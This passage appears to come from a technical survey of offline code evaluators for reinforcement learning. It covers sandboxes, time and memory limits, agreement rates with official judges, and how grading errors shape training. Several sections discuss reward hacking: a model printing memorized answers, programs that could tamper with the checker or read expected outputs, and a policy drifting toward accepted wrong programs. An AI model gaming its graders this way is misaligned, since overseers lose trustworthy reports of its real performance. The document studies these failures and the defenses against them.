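Suppose a problem has a time limit of two seconds, and a correct program takes 1.9 seconds on its slowest official test. If every program takes 10% longer on the local machine, this one takes 2.09 seconds, and an offline evaluator with the official limit rejects it. The table shows the verdicts for five programs under three local limits.

| Official time | Official verdict | Local time | Local limit 2 s | Local limit 2.2 s | Local limit 6 s |
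|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | Accepted | 0.44 s | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1.90 s | Accepted | 2.09 s | **Rejected** | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2.20 s | Time limit exceeded | 2.42 s | Rejected | Rejected | **Accepted** |
| 5.00 s | Time limit exceeded | 5.50 s | Rejected | Rejected | **Accepted** |
| 20.00 s | Time limit exceeded | 22.00 s | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Raising the limit by the same 10% gives the official verdict for all five programs. A six-second limit also removes the false rejection, but it wrongly accepts two slow programs. One of them could be the naive tree program from the previous section, which takes 5 billion steps on a chain, or about five seconds at a billion steps per second.

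Luo and colleagues trained DeepCoder with a loose limit of 6 to 12 seconds per test. For problems with hundreds of tests, they ran only the 15 with the longest inputs, which tend to expose slow programs. However, a program for a problem with a two-second limit times out only if it takes at least three times that long. But under a strict limit, many sound algorithms might have timed out because DeepCoder writes Python, which usually runs much more slowly than C++.

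Scaling the time limit works only if all programs slow down by the same factor. Suppose the local machine has slow memory, so that programs doing mostly arithmetic take 10% longer and programs that jump around a large table take 40% longer. A correct program that uses a large table goes from 1.8 to 2.52 seconds, while an arithmetic program that exceeds the official limit goes from 2.2 to 2.42 seconds. Any local limit that accepts the correct program also accepts the slow one.

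Kattis's default rule leaves margins on both sides of the time limit, which absorb some of the speed difference between the local and official machines. A local machine could take anywhere from two thirds to twice the official time without changing the verdict on any of the problem setters' own solutions. The policy's programs have no such margin, because a clumsy version of the right algorithm can have a running time anywhere within the margins around the limit.

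### Load, clocks and start-up

A program's running time can vary on identical hardware because a training step sends hundreds of programs to the grader at once. If two of them share a processor core, each gets about half of the core's time. A program that needs 1.2 seconds then finishes after about 2.4 seconds and fails a two-second limit on wall-clock time, or total elapsed time. Processor time counts only the periods when the program is running. Slides from UT Austin give the example of a job that takes ten seconds of wall-clock time but only five seconds of processor time.

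A limit on processor time is fairer under load than a wall-clock limit, but both are needed, since a program that sleeps forever uses almost no processor time. Load still increases the processor time each program uses, because programs on neighboring cores compete for memory and cache. Reserving two cores for each running program, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this competition.

CPU time and wall-clock time also differ for multithreaded programs. If a program splits three seconds of CPU time evenly across three cores, Kattis rejects it under a two-second limit, but a local evaluator that checks only wall-clock time accepts it after about one second.

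Some programs time themselves, improving an answer until the time limit is near and then printing the best one found. In *Codeforces uses Windows*, jkrs2 (2023) warns that the standard C++ function for measuring processor time doesn't always measure it on Codeforces, but adds that the post's details are unchecked. On Linux the function does measure processor time, so a program that stops after 1.8 seconds of processor time exceeds a two-second wall-clock limit if the sandbox pauses it for 0.3 seconds.

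Start-up time matters because the grader restarts the program for every test. If the Java runtime takes 0.2 seconds to start, a program with a one-second limit has only 0.8 seconds left to run. Start-up is slower on a busy machine, and a poorly designed grader may also count sandbox set-up time toward the limit.

### Compilers, builds and stacks

Codeforces publishes the commands that it uses to compile and run programs. In the list from Vladosiya (2023), the C++14 and C++17 compilers produce 32-bit programs, while a newer C++20 compiler produces 64-bit ones. The commands turn on optimization, set the stack to 256 megabytes and define a marker called ONLINE_JUDGE. Each of these settings can change a verdict:

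- **Optimization.** Without it, a C++ program can run several times slower and exceed the limit.
- **Stack size.** The stack holds the data of function calls that have not finished. In the course problem, a recursive solution on a chain of 200,000 courses may have 200,000 unfinished calls. At 100 bytes each, they need 20 megabytes. That fits on Codeforces' stack but crashes under the usual Linux default of eight.
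- **The marker.** Many contestants write programs that read from a file on their own computer unless ONLINE_JUDGE is defined. Without the marker, such a program looks for a file that doesn't exist in the sandbox.
- **32- or 64-bit builds.** A memory address takes four bytes in a 32-bit build and eight in a 64-bit build, so a program made mostly of linked nodes can need almost twice as much memory in the larger format.
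- **Operating system.** On Windows, which Codeforces uses, the C++ type "long" can't hold 3,000,000,000, even in a 64-bit build. On 64-bit Linux it can. A program that needs such a number may get a wrong answer on Codeforces and pass in a Linux sandbox.

The official environment can also have faults. pajenegod found that adding one line, which creates 40,000 short lists that the program never uses, could make an accepted C++ program time out on Codeforces. The slowdown occurred in 64-bit builds when the program read a large input, such as 200,000 numbers, in the standard way. According to ToxicPie9, the bug could make code run 100 times slower, seemingly at random, and replacing the memory allocation functions avoided it. A Linux sandbox would probably accept these programs, which would count as false acceptance, but few developers would want to penalize a policy for triggering a bug in the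 judge.

To avoid false time-outs and crashes, Shi and colleagues reproduced Codeforces' Windows compilers for CodeHacker. They copied four C++ configurations, two 32-bit and two 64-bit, with the official compiler versions, flags and stack size. CodeHacker looks for inputs that break particular programs, so a crash caused by a small stack would have looked like a successful attack. The team doesn't report how many verdicts the Windows setup changed. Processor speed still has to be calibrated even when the compilers match.

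### Counting memory

A memory limit can apply to the memory a program uses or to its address space, which includes memory it has reserved but not touched. The documentation of silicube, a library for running code in a sandbox, recommends limiting actual use for Java and Go, whose runtimes reserve large amounts of address space. If a Java runtime reserves four gigabytes and uses 100 megabytes, a 256-megabyte limit on address space stops every Java program before it reads any input.

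The sandbox can also reject a C++ program that declares a 400-megabyte table and fills only an eighth of it. Whether that rejection is an error depends on how the official judge counts memory.

The method of limiting memory may change without the developer noticing. Silicube limits actual memory use through cgroups, a Linux feature that controls the resources of a group of processes, and falls back to limiting address space where cgroups are unavailable. Two machines with the same settings file can therefore enforce different limits.

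### SandboxFusion and language versions

Many teams prefer to use one sandbox for all their tasks rather than a copy of each judge. ByteDance released one, SandboxFusion, with *FullStack Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,374 programming problems in 16 languages. SandboxFusion runs code in 23 languages, supports more than ten datasets and needs only one server. A grader sends it a program and an input, and it returns the program's output and exit code. For contest problems, it compares the output with the expected output. Wang and colleagues point users of CodeContests+ to SandboxFusion for running their generators and grading programs.

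When versions of a language are incompatible, SandboxFusion uses the newer and more popular one, though it also provides a way to run code in a separate environment with older packages. This policy is sensible for new code, but records of old contests contain programs written for old versions. For example, 7/2 is 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. Similarly, a C++ program with a global variable called "data" may compile as C++14 but fail to compile as C++17, which added a standard function of that name.

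SandboxFusion's developers compare it with three other sandboxes on supported languages, security and ease of deployment. The comparison helps in choosing a tool, but it doesn't measure how often SandboxFusion's verdicts match a contest judge's.

### Judge against Firejail

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts between two sandboxes in their paper on *Klear-CodeTest*, a dataset from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They ran solutions from CodeContests in Judge, a sandbox they built, and in Firejail, a widely used Linux sandbox. The public-test comparison used 8,234 problems with Python 3 solutions.

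| Tests | Passed in Firejail | Passed in Judge | Firejail time | Judge time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 6,851 | 7,058 | 1,006 s | 902 s |
| 50 per problem | 6,302 | 6,389 | 18,299 s | 10,642 s |
| 100 per problem | 6,241 | 6,327 | 28,014 s | 15,514 s |

On the public tests, Judge passed 207 more solutions (2.5% of the total). The gap was 87 with 50 tests per problem and 86 with 100. If random failures on single tests had caused the gap, doubling the number of tests should have widened it. A more likely cause is something that affects certain programs consistently, such as a blocked system call or extra running time.

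The comparison shows that changing the sandbox changes verdicts, but it does not show that Judge's verdicts are closer to the official ones. The comparison counts only passes, and a sandbox that wrongly accepted slow programs would also pass more solutions. Failures in Judge cannot all be attributed to the sandbox either, because CodeContests has invalid inputs and lacks checkers.

Fu and colleagues also report rates by language for their test suites:

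| Language | Reported TPR | Reported TNR |
|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 86.6% | 93.6% |
| Python 3 | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| Python 2 | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| All | 91.4% | 87.8% |

The table is poor evidence about how language affects agreement. Three DeepSeek models wrote the programs, and the team used no official verdicts, instead labeling a program correct if it passed the public tests, the generated tests in CodeContests and the team's own tests. A program that passes all these tests must pass each suite, so every suite's TPR should be 100%. Yet the reported TPR is 91.4% for the team's suite and 71.9% for the public tests. The team may have calculated precision instead, which would explain why the larger suites score higher.

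The team didn't try Judge in reinforcement learning. Its training runs used Firejail.

### Calibrating the limits

Past submissions offer a more direct way to set limits, because many of them come with official verdicts. A developer can calibrate the time limit as follows:

1. Collect officially accepted programs and programs that officially exceeded the time limit, separately for each language.
2. Run them on the local tests with a very generous limit, using the same machines and the same load as in training.
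3. Divide each program's slowest time by the problem's official limit.
4. Choose a multiplier for the official limit that separates the two groups as well as possible.

Suppose there are 200 programs in each group, with the results below.

| Multiplier | Accepted programs rejected locally | Timed-out programs accepted locally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 (6%) | 10 (5%) |
| 1.25 | 3 (1.5%) | 18 (9%) |
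| 2.0 | 0 | 44 (22%) |

The best multiplier depends on the mix of correct and slow programs the policy writes. If it writes 100 correct programs and 300 slow ones, a multiplier of 1.0 causes about 21 errors, 1.25 causes about 29, and 2.0 causes 66. With 300 correct programs and 50 slow ones, the same multipliers cause about 21, 9 and 11 errors, so 1.25 is best. These totals treat rejecting a correct program and accepting a slow one as equally harmful, but one may be worse for training than the other.

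If programs that officially timed out finish quickly in step 2, the local tests are usually too small, and tightening the time limit won't fix that. A slow sandbox can cause this problem. When an accepted solution times out on a generated input, Fu and colleagues send the error back to the language model so it can revise the generator. If a slow machine caused the timeout, the model may make the inputs smaller, and the new tests will catch fewer slow programs.

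Memory limits need the same treatment, comparing officially accepted programs with programs that exceeded the memory limit. The developer should measure peak memory with the same method the evaluator will use to enforce the limit.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Even after calibration, a program whose running time is close to the limit can pass on one run and fail on another. If it has a 10% chance of timing out on each of five large tests, it fails about 41% of the time. Interference from other jobs usually adds time, so a grader can rerun tests that narrowly time out and keep the fastest result. With three runs per test, the chance of failure falls to about 0.5%, provided the delays are independent, which they may not be if the machine stays busy.

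*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, an October 2026 study, measured instability in a different setting, AI-written repairs to real software. It reran each of 1,929 archived evaluations three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. Only two gave mixed results with four cores, and the same two were the only ones whose majority verdict changed with a quarter of a core.

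That is a low rate, but no run timed out, so the time limits on these tests were evidently generous. Contest limits are often tighter, and cutting the CPU allocation from four cores to a quarter of a core would make many contest programs exceed a wall-clock limit.

Repeating a run on one machine also misses differences between machines. When the team repeated the whole experiment on a second computer, seven evaluations of one task that had passed in all 42 runs on the first machine failed in all 42 on the second. The logs showed database errors, but the team didn't find the cause. Rebuilding the software images in which the tests run changed another 16 majority verdicts, or 0.83%. In eight of those cases, the repair had failed every time with the old images and passed every time with the new ones. Looking only for mixed results on one machine would have missed all 15 of these consistent reversals.

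### Keeping programs away from the answers

A sandbox also has to stop a program from influencing its own grade. If a program can read the expected outputs, it can print them without solving the problem. If it can alter the checker or the file that records the verdict, it can pass with the wrong output. Once one rollout earns a reward this way, even by chance, training makes similar programs more likely.

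The safest arrangement is to keep the expected outputs and the checker outside the sandbox and compare outputs after the program has stopped. The program can then read only its input, but it can still pass by printing a memorized answer for that input. Luo and colleagues found that problems with fewer than five tests encouraged their model to do this, so they dropped those problems.

Judge runs programs as a user with few privileges, cuts off the network, makes the file system read-only outside the working directory, and allows only listed system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). SandboxFusion has simpler protection, with separate file systems and networks but no fine-grained permissions, because its developers built it mainly for internal evaluation.

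Sandbox protections can also cause false rejections. Judge allows 78 different system calls for C and C++ and 312 for Python, and stops a program that makes any other. It also intercepts each call, which takes time. If each interception took five microseconds, a program that made a separate call for each of 200,000 lines of output would take one second longer.

### Removing network access

Deciding whether to allow network access is harder when grading software repairs. Some tests need to download packages, but AI agents have used package servers to retrieve code from GitHub, where the official fix may be available. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* examines how taking the grader offline affects accepted repairs.

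SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, has an option to disable the network. Of the 281 accepted repairs that could be evaluated, the option changed the available packages for only 59, all in Go. None of the 59 failed. If their outcomes are independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 59 attempts. The other 222 ran under identical conditions with and without the option, so they add nothing to this estimate.

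One Go task's reference solution failed every offline run because it couldn't download its packages. A developer would notice this by running the solution offline.

The next problem is more worrying because that check would have missed it. The researchers also built an offline store of the packages that each reference solution needs. They tested it on 11 tasks, picked because the reference solution changes its packages. The reference solution always passed, but 6 of 15 other accepted repairs failed. All six passed once the researchers supplied the packages that those repairs used. The researchers chose tasks where trouble was likely, so the 40% failure rate doesn't apply to repairs in general.

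Contest programs can depend on installed packages. If an official judge provides NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and the local sandbox doesn't, every accepted program that uses NumPy fails locally. A reference solution in plain Python still passes, so to find such errors, a developer has to run a varied set of accepted programs whenever the sandbox changes.

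## Whose programs the agreement is measured on

An offline evaluator's TPR and TNR depend on which programs it grades, even if its tests, checker and sandbox stay the same. Suppose a test suite catches 98% of the programs that give wrong answers but only 80% of those that are too slow. Its TNR is 95.3% if 15% of the officially rejected programs are too slow and the rest give wrong answers, but falls to 89% if half are too slow.

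Real groups of programs differ this much. He et al. found time-outs about twice as common among models' rejected programs as among people's. On the AetherCode benchmark, Wang et al. report that wrong answers make up about 70% to 80% of most models' failures. For Claude models, about half of the failures are time-outs, because these models tend to write correct but slow algorithms on hard problems. GLM-4.5 often fails to compile, and in more than half of those cases it had used the wrong language, such as Python instead of C++. Any evaluator rejects a program that doesn't compile, so these failures raise the TNR without showing that the tests are good.

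### Four groups of programs

Developers can measure agreement on human submissions, on programs from a fixed model, on programs from the policy during training, or on programs that have already passed another test suite. Human submissions are the easiest to get because public datasets contain more than a million with official verdicts. The policy's own programs matter most for training, but they have no official verdicts until someone submits them. A developer can submit a fixed model's programs once and reuse the verdicts, but the policy may make different mistakes.

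Zhou and colleagues' system agreed with the official verdict on 91.1% of 195,988 human submissions and 98.7% of model-written programs. Among the human submissions, it wrongly rejected 14.1% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 3.7% of the incorrect ones. The higher agreement on model-written programs may not be due to who wrote them, because the problems were also different, a newer model had written the tests, and the share of correct programs fell from a half to a quarter. The last change alone would have raised agreement from 91.1% to 93.7%, about a third of the difference.

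Results for a single dataset can vary just as widely. Zhou and colleagues' error rates for He and colleagues' HardTests suites correspond to a TPR of 74.2% and a TNR of 87.9%. *CodeContests-O* (2026), which presents a rival dataset with tests revised over several rounds of feedback, reports 68.1% and 89.2%. Shi and colleagues found 98.3% and 79.3% on problems with standard judging, and 86.6% and 75.4% on problems that need a special checker. They first removed invalid inputs and, for the second group, replaced the checkers with their own, so they changed the evaluator as well as the sample. They also used only C++ programs. The published rates don't show how much each difference affected the results.

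Incorrect programs that have already passed one test suite are especially hard for another suite to catch. In the earlier example with 1,000 programs, the evaluator wrongly accepted 45 of the 900 incorrect ones. Suppose a second suite also wrongly accepts 45, and 36 of those are the same programs. Its TNR is 95% on all the incorrect programs but only 20% on the 45 that passed the first suite, so the overall TNR greatly overstates how many of the remaining errors it would catch.

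*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) selects hard programs differently. It records which tests each wrong program fails as a row of zeros and ones, then picks a small set of programs whose rows are linearly independent. Programs that fail the same tests therefore count only once. On 100 problems, one set of generated tests caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but just over half of those in the selected set. Neither figure is necessarily the TNR during training, which depends on how often the policy makes each mistake. The selected set is better for finding gaps in the tests, while an unselected sample of the policy's programs is better for estimating how often those gaps affect rewards.

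### How AetherCode reached 100%

Wang and colleagues collected over 30,000 human solutions to AetherCode's 456 problems, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. They used the generator and validator agents from CodeContests+ to write tests, and people corrected the validators by hand. The tests accepted all the correct solutions and rejected 89.9% of the incorrect ones.

To catch the remaining tenth, the team recruited 67 competitive programmers, most with Codeforces ratings above 2000 and a few above 2600 (International Grandmaster level). They studied the incorrect solutions and wrote inputs to break them. Adding these inputs raised the TNR to 100%, and the TPR was also 100%. The final suites average 47 tests per problem.

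The 89.9% is a reasonable estimate of how the automatic tests would do on other human solutions to these problems, because the generator agent works from the problem statement and not from the incorrect solutions. The experts wrote tests to break particular programs and continued until all of those programs failed, so their 100% doesn't estimate how their tests would do on other solutions. Tests written this way can reach 100% however many other mistakes they would miss.

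How much such a test helps with unseen programs depends on the mistake. In the course problem, a chain of 200,000 courses would break almost every program that rescans the list after each choice. Some programs compare long strings by calculating a short number, or hash, from each one, using a constant chosen by the programmer. An expert can break one of these programs by constructing two different strings that have the same hash under its constant, but a program that uses a different constant would probably still pass.

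A held-out set, which the test writers never see, can distinguish these cases. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incorrect programs and sets aside half of the programs for each problem before the experts start. The automatic tests catch 450 of the 500 programs in each half. The experts then write tests that catch the remaining 50 in the half they can see, raising its TNR to 100%. If the new tests also catch 40 of the remaining 50 in the hidden half, the held-out TNR is 98%. If they catch only 5, it is 91%.

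The submissions have to be split within each problem, because holding out whole problems would test the experts' method and not the suites they produced. All of one contestant's submissions should go into the same half, because contestants often resubmit a program after changing a line or two, and a test written for one version would probably catch the other.

The number of programs matters too. A suite that catches all 20 held-out incorrect programs for one problem could still miss up to 14% of such programs, at 95% confidence. With 50 programs, the limit is about 6%. AetherCode's 100% doesn't justify even these limits, because the experts had seen the programs.

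Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 100% may not be enough for problems with fewer than 50 collected incorrect solutions. A review team therefore checked the tests for every problem. Each member had at least three ICPC gold medals and two years' experience setting problems. The team added missing cases and wrote new incorrect and slow solutions to see whether the tests would reject them. These solutions are a small held-out set the first time they are run, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many passed.

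### Attacking the programs that survive

Shi and colleagues automated much of this work in CodeHacker. In CodeContests+, they identified about 6,000 pairs of problems and programs where the official label differed from the verdict of the dataset's tests. CodeHacker targets wrong programs that those tests accept, so the tests' true negative rate (TNR) on these programs is zero by construction.

CodeHacker first repairs the validators and checkers. A language model looks for invalid inputs that the validator accepts and valid inputs that it rejects. The model rewrites the validator after each success and stops after several failed attempts in a row.

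This process found validators that were too strict and others that were too loose. One Codeforces problem involves memory blocks whose sizes are powers of two, starting with 2⁰ = 1. The CodeContests+ validator required an exponent of at least 1, so it rejected every input with a block of size 1. Another problem allows at most 2,000 people and 100,000 friendships. Its validator allowed almost 2 million friendships, one for every pair of people, which could make a correct program time out.

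To test a checker, the model writes wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that look unusual. It might mislabel some of these outputs, so it uses only small inputs and explains how it got each answer. A second model reviews the result. People had to help in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

CodeHacker then attacks the wrong programs in three ways:

- Stress tests use random, very large or unusually shaped inputs, such as a tree that is one long chain.
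- For targeted attacks, a model reads the program, tries small inputs in a sandbox and calculates how many steps the worst case would take. It then writes an input, or a generator for a large one.
- Anti-hash attacks look for two strings with the same hash. For a 32-bit hash, about 75,000 random strings are enough for an even chance that two match. Only about 0.4% of the programs used hashes of the kind these attacks target, but the attacks broke all of those.

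An attack counts only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it, and the target program fails on it. CodeHacker broke 64.8% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2 writing the attacks and 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini. When DeepSeek V3.2 didn't reason before answering, the rate fell to 23.8%.

People reviewed all the repaired validators and checkers. Expert programmers also inspected 600 randomly chosen attacks and found that every input was valid and made its target fail, so the true share of faulty attacks is probably below 0.5%.

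Shi and colleagues report how each step changed agreement on 1,000 problems that need a special checker:

| Evaluator | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 95.34% | 82.18% |
| With repaired validators | 95.50% | 82.08% |
| With repaired checkers as well | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| With the successful attacks added as tests | 96.38% | 96.05% |

Repairing the validators slightly lowered the true negative rate, which can happen when invalid inputs are removed. The attacks account for most of the later rise in that rate. On 1,000 problems with standard judging, they raised the true negative rate from 85.7% to 96.3% and lowered the true positive rate from 96.0% to 95.9%.

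Like AetherCode's 100%, these TNRs include programs that the new tests were written to break, so they probably overstate how well the tests would do on new programs. One sign that the tests do generalize is that they removed about three quarters of the false acceptances, although DeepSeek V3.2, the best single attacker, broke only 64.8% of its targets. Tests written for one program may have broken others, but combining attacks from several models could also explain the difference.

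Second, the tests lowered the scores of language models whose programs weren't the original targets. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B's score without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. The new tests therefore rejected about 2% of DeepSeek's previously accepted programs and 7% of Qwen's. Shi and colleagues don't give official verdicts for these programs, so some of the new rejections could be mistakes.

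Shi and colleagues interpret the drop in TPR as a correction, in which the new tests exposed bugs that the official judge had missed. That is plausible, but the audit of 600 attacks doesn't confirm it, because the experts checked that the attacks broke their targets, which the official judge had already rejected. Confirming it would require inspecting the officially accepted programs that the new tests reject. The attacks also explain only a small part of the disagreement. On the problems with special checkers, the evaluator rejected 3.4% of officially accepted programs before the attacks were added and 3.6% afterward.

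### When the policy changes its programs

A policy can learn to write incorrect programs that its graders often accept. Luo and colleagues saw DeepCoder do this by printing memorized answers on problems with fewer than five tests. Presumably the model had seen some of the answers before, since the problems came from public datasets.

Luo and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but it could matter a lot. For example, if one in 1,000 wrong programs for a problem prints the stored answers at the start of training, and the tests catch all the others, the TNR is 99.9%. Programs that pass this way earn a reward, so half of the wrong programs might later use the trick. The TNR would then be 50% with the same tests, but the TNR on old human submissions would not change.

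The training reward doesn't reveal such a change. DeepCoder's average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. With a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.95, this would mean the share of correct programs rose from 59% to 70%. But the reward would have risen just as much if the share had stayed at 59% and the TNR had fallen to 0.71. On LiveCodeBench problems outside its training set, DeepCoder scored 60.6%, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from, so at least some of the improvement was real.

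There is limited evidence that this kind of drift is common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. One found that the true negative rate of a verifier working without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger. That study didn't involve training, and Gupta and Joshi consider it only a hypothesis that graders with reference answers or tests become less accurate as the policy improves.

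Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tracked false acceptances during training and found that their share did not grow. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A second suite, with about 105 tests per task, served as the standard in place of an official judge. Zhang trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps. For the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat for a second model and fell for the third. Doubling the number of steps produced no growth either.

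Zhang also searched the wrongly rewarded programs for signs of deliberate tricks and found none, even though most of these tasks would have failed DeepCoder's five-test rule. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. DeepCoder has 14 billion parameters, and smaller models may be less able to find such tricks or may need longer to find them.

Because the mistakes were there from the start, Zhang could predict which tasks would have the most false acceptances. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the small suite failed the large one. This share had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. The prediction is weaker for hard tasks, where few of the 16 programs pass. If four pass the small suite and none fails the large one, the true share could still be as high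 as 60%.

### Near-correct and unfamiliar programs

*Aletheia* examines how the accuracy of learned verifiers, which are language models that judge code without running it, changes across several groups of programs. Each question gives the verifier two to five programs for a contest problem, and it has to pick the only one that passes all the tests. The programs in the training questions come from weaker models, and the wrong ones pass at most half of the tests.

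The table shows how often the best verifier of each size chose correctly. Guessing would be right 32.1% of the time.

| Programs | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training programs | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Written by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Altered to mislead the verifier | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

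Two verifiers that score similarly on one group of programs can differ on another. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with a shorter limit on its reasoning scored 73.2% on familiar programs, close to the 74.8% of the best 7-billion-parameter verifier. On the altered programs, it scored 58.1%, while the smaller verifier scored 65.0%. These two groups use the same problems, but the groups with stronger models and near-correct programs use other problems, so comparisons with them are less exact.

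These figures don't carry over directly to evaluators that run tests, since misleading comments, for instance, can't change a program's output. But nearly correct programs are harder for tests to catch too. If a wrong program fails on half of all inputs, 25 random tests will almost certainly expose it. If it fails on only 2% of inputs, all 25 will miss it about 60% of the time. As a policy learns to avoid obvious mistakes during training, the evaluator's TNR may therefore fall, even if the policy never learns to exploit the tests.

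### When to measure again

After changing the evaluator's tests, checker, limits, compilers or machines, a developer can rerun stored programs to measure agreement again. The programs' official verdicts still apply as long as the contest's own tests and judge haven't changed, so the rerun takes only computing time.

A developer needs new official verdicts when the programs change. Starting from a different model, switching languages or moving to harder problems changes them, and continued training may change them gradually. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own programs at the start and end of training. An extra check in between makes sense if the reward keeps rising while scores on separate tests don't, or if many accepted programs suddenly contain long lists of stored answers.

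After developers use known failures to improve a test suite, they also need to estimate its TNR again on programs that nobody used to write the tests. The old programs are still useful for checking that later changes don't let the same mistakes through.

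## What grading errors do to reinforcement learning

Training favors programs that earn more than the average reward for their problem. Grading errors therefore harm training by moving programs to the wrong side of that average, or by shrinking the difference in reward between correct and incorrect programs.

### What a program earns on average

Suppose the reward is 1 if the offline evaluator accepts a program and 0 if it doesn't. Correct programs then earn TPR on average, and wrong ones earn 1 − TNR. If c is 1 for a program that the official judge would accept and 0 for any other, one formula covers both cases:

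expected offline reward = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × c

The first term is the same for correct and wrong programs, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the problem's average reward. That leaves TPR + TNR − 1, the difference in expected reward between a correct program and a wrong one. Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. The evaluator in the earlier examples has a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.95, so its J is 0.93.

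If grading errors depend only on whether a program is correct, they shrink the learning signal but keep its direction as long as J (TPR + TNR − 1) is above 0. At J = 0, the evaluator accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, so the policy learns nothing. Below 0, wrong programs earn more reward on average than correct ones. A faulty reference solution can make J negative on a single problem, because programs with the same mistake pass and correct ones fail.

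Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how w, the share of wrong programs on a problem, changes during training:

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the problem's rewards. w shrinks toward 0 when J is positive and grows toward 1 when J is negative. If w starts at 1, it stays there whatever J is, because there is no correct program to reinforce.

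The errors also change σ, so J alone doesn't give the speed of learning. With a perfect evaluator, J / σ would be 1 / √[w(1 − w)]. Dividing the actual J / σ by this value gives J × √[w(1 − w)] / σ, which is the phi coefficient defined earlier. Phi is therefore the fraction of the learning signal that remains despite the errors. The phi values calculated earlier show that the example evaluator's errors remove a fifth of the signal when 10% of the programs are correct and three fifths when 1% are.

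Two evaluators with the same J can also affect learning very differently. An evaluator that only makes false rejections (TPR 0.3, TNR 1) and one that only makes false acceptances (TPR 1, TNR 0.3) both have a J of 0.3. When 10% of the programs are correct, phi is 0.53 for the first and 0.20 for the second. When 90% are correct, the values swap. False acceptances therefore slow learning more than false rejections do on hard problems, and less on easy ones.

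### Errors that favor one kind of program

The formula treats all wrong programs alike, but real test suites miss some kinds of mistakes and catch others. Suppose that at the start, 20% of a policy's programs for the course problem use a queue and are correct, 5% rescan the list after every choice and are too slow, and 75% are wrong in some other way.

The offline tests are small, so they accept every rescanning program, but they reject all the other wrong programs. The queue programs load an extra library at startup, which makes 40% of them time out on a busy machine. The TPR is then 0.60 and the TNR 0.94, so J is 0.54, well above 0.

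The table shows what happens if each kind's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its reward and the average. This simplifies the real update.

| Point in training | Queue (correct) | Rescanning (too slow) | Other wrong programs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.17 |
| Peak accuracy | 41% | 35% | 24% | 0.60 |
| Later | 26% | 71% | 3% | 0.87 |
| Much later | 7% | 93% | Under 1% | 0.97 |

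At first, both kinds of accepted programs replace the ones that always fail, and official accuracy doubles. Queue programs earn 0.60, so they start to disappear once the average reward passes that level. By the last row, nearly all the wrong programs are rescanning ones, so the TNR is close to 0 and J has fallen to about −0.4. No one could have predicted this from the value of J at the start.

If the busy machine hadn't rejected any queue programs, queue and rescanning programs would both have earned a reward of 1 and grown in number at the same rate. The policy would have ended with four queue programs for every rescanning one, and an official accuracy of 80%. False acceptances alone would have limited accuracy, but it fell because the machine also rejected correct programs.

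Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the general name for training on automatic checks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that a developer generally can't detect accepted errors from what training reveals. The last column of the table looks like a very successful run.

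### One wrong program among eight

Many teams use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it called DAPO. Both compare each program with the other rollouts for the same problem by calculating its advantage, which sets how strongly the update favors or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the evaluator accepts k programs out of G, each accepted program gets an advantage of √[(G − k) / k] and each rejected one gets −√[k / (G − k)]. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. With eight rollouts, the advantages are as follows.

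| Accepted programs | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If none of the eight programs is correct and the evaluator accepts one by mistake, that program gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The other seven, which are also wrong, get −0.38. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives the accepted program +2.47.) On an easier problem with six correct programs, mistakenly accepting one of the two wrong ones gives it only +0.38, so the error has one-seventh as much weight in the policy update.

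With a perfect evaluator, a group with no correct programs would produce no update. With eight attempts per group, independent errors and a TNR of 0.95, about 34% of such groups will contain at least one false acceptance.

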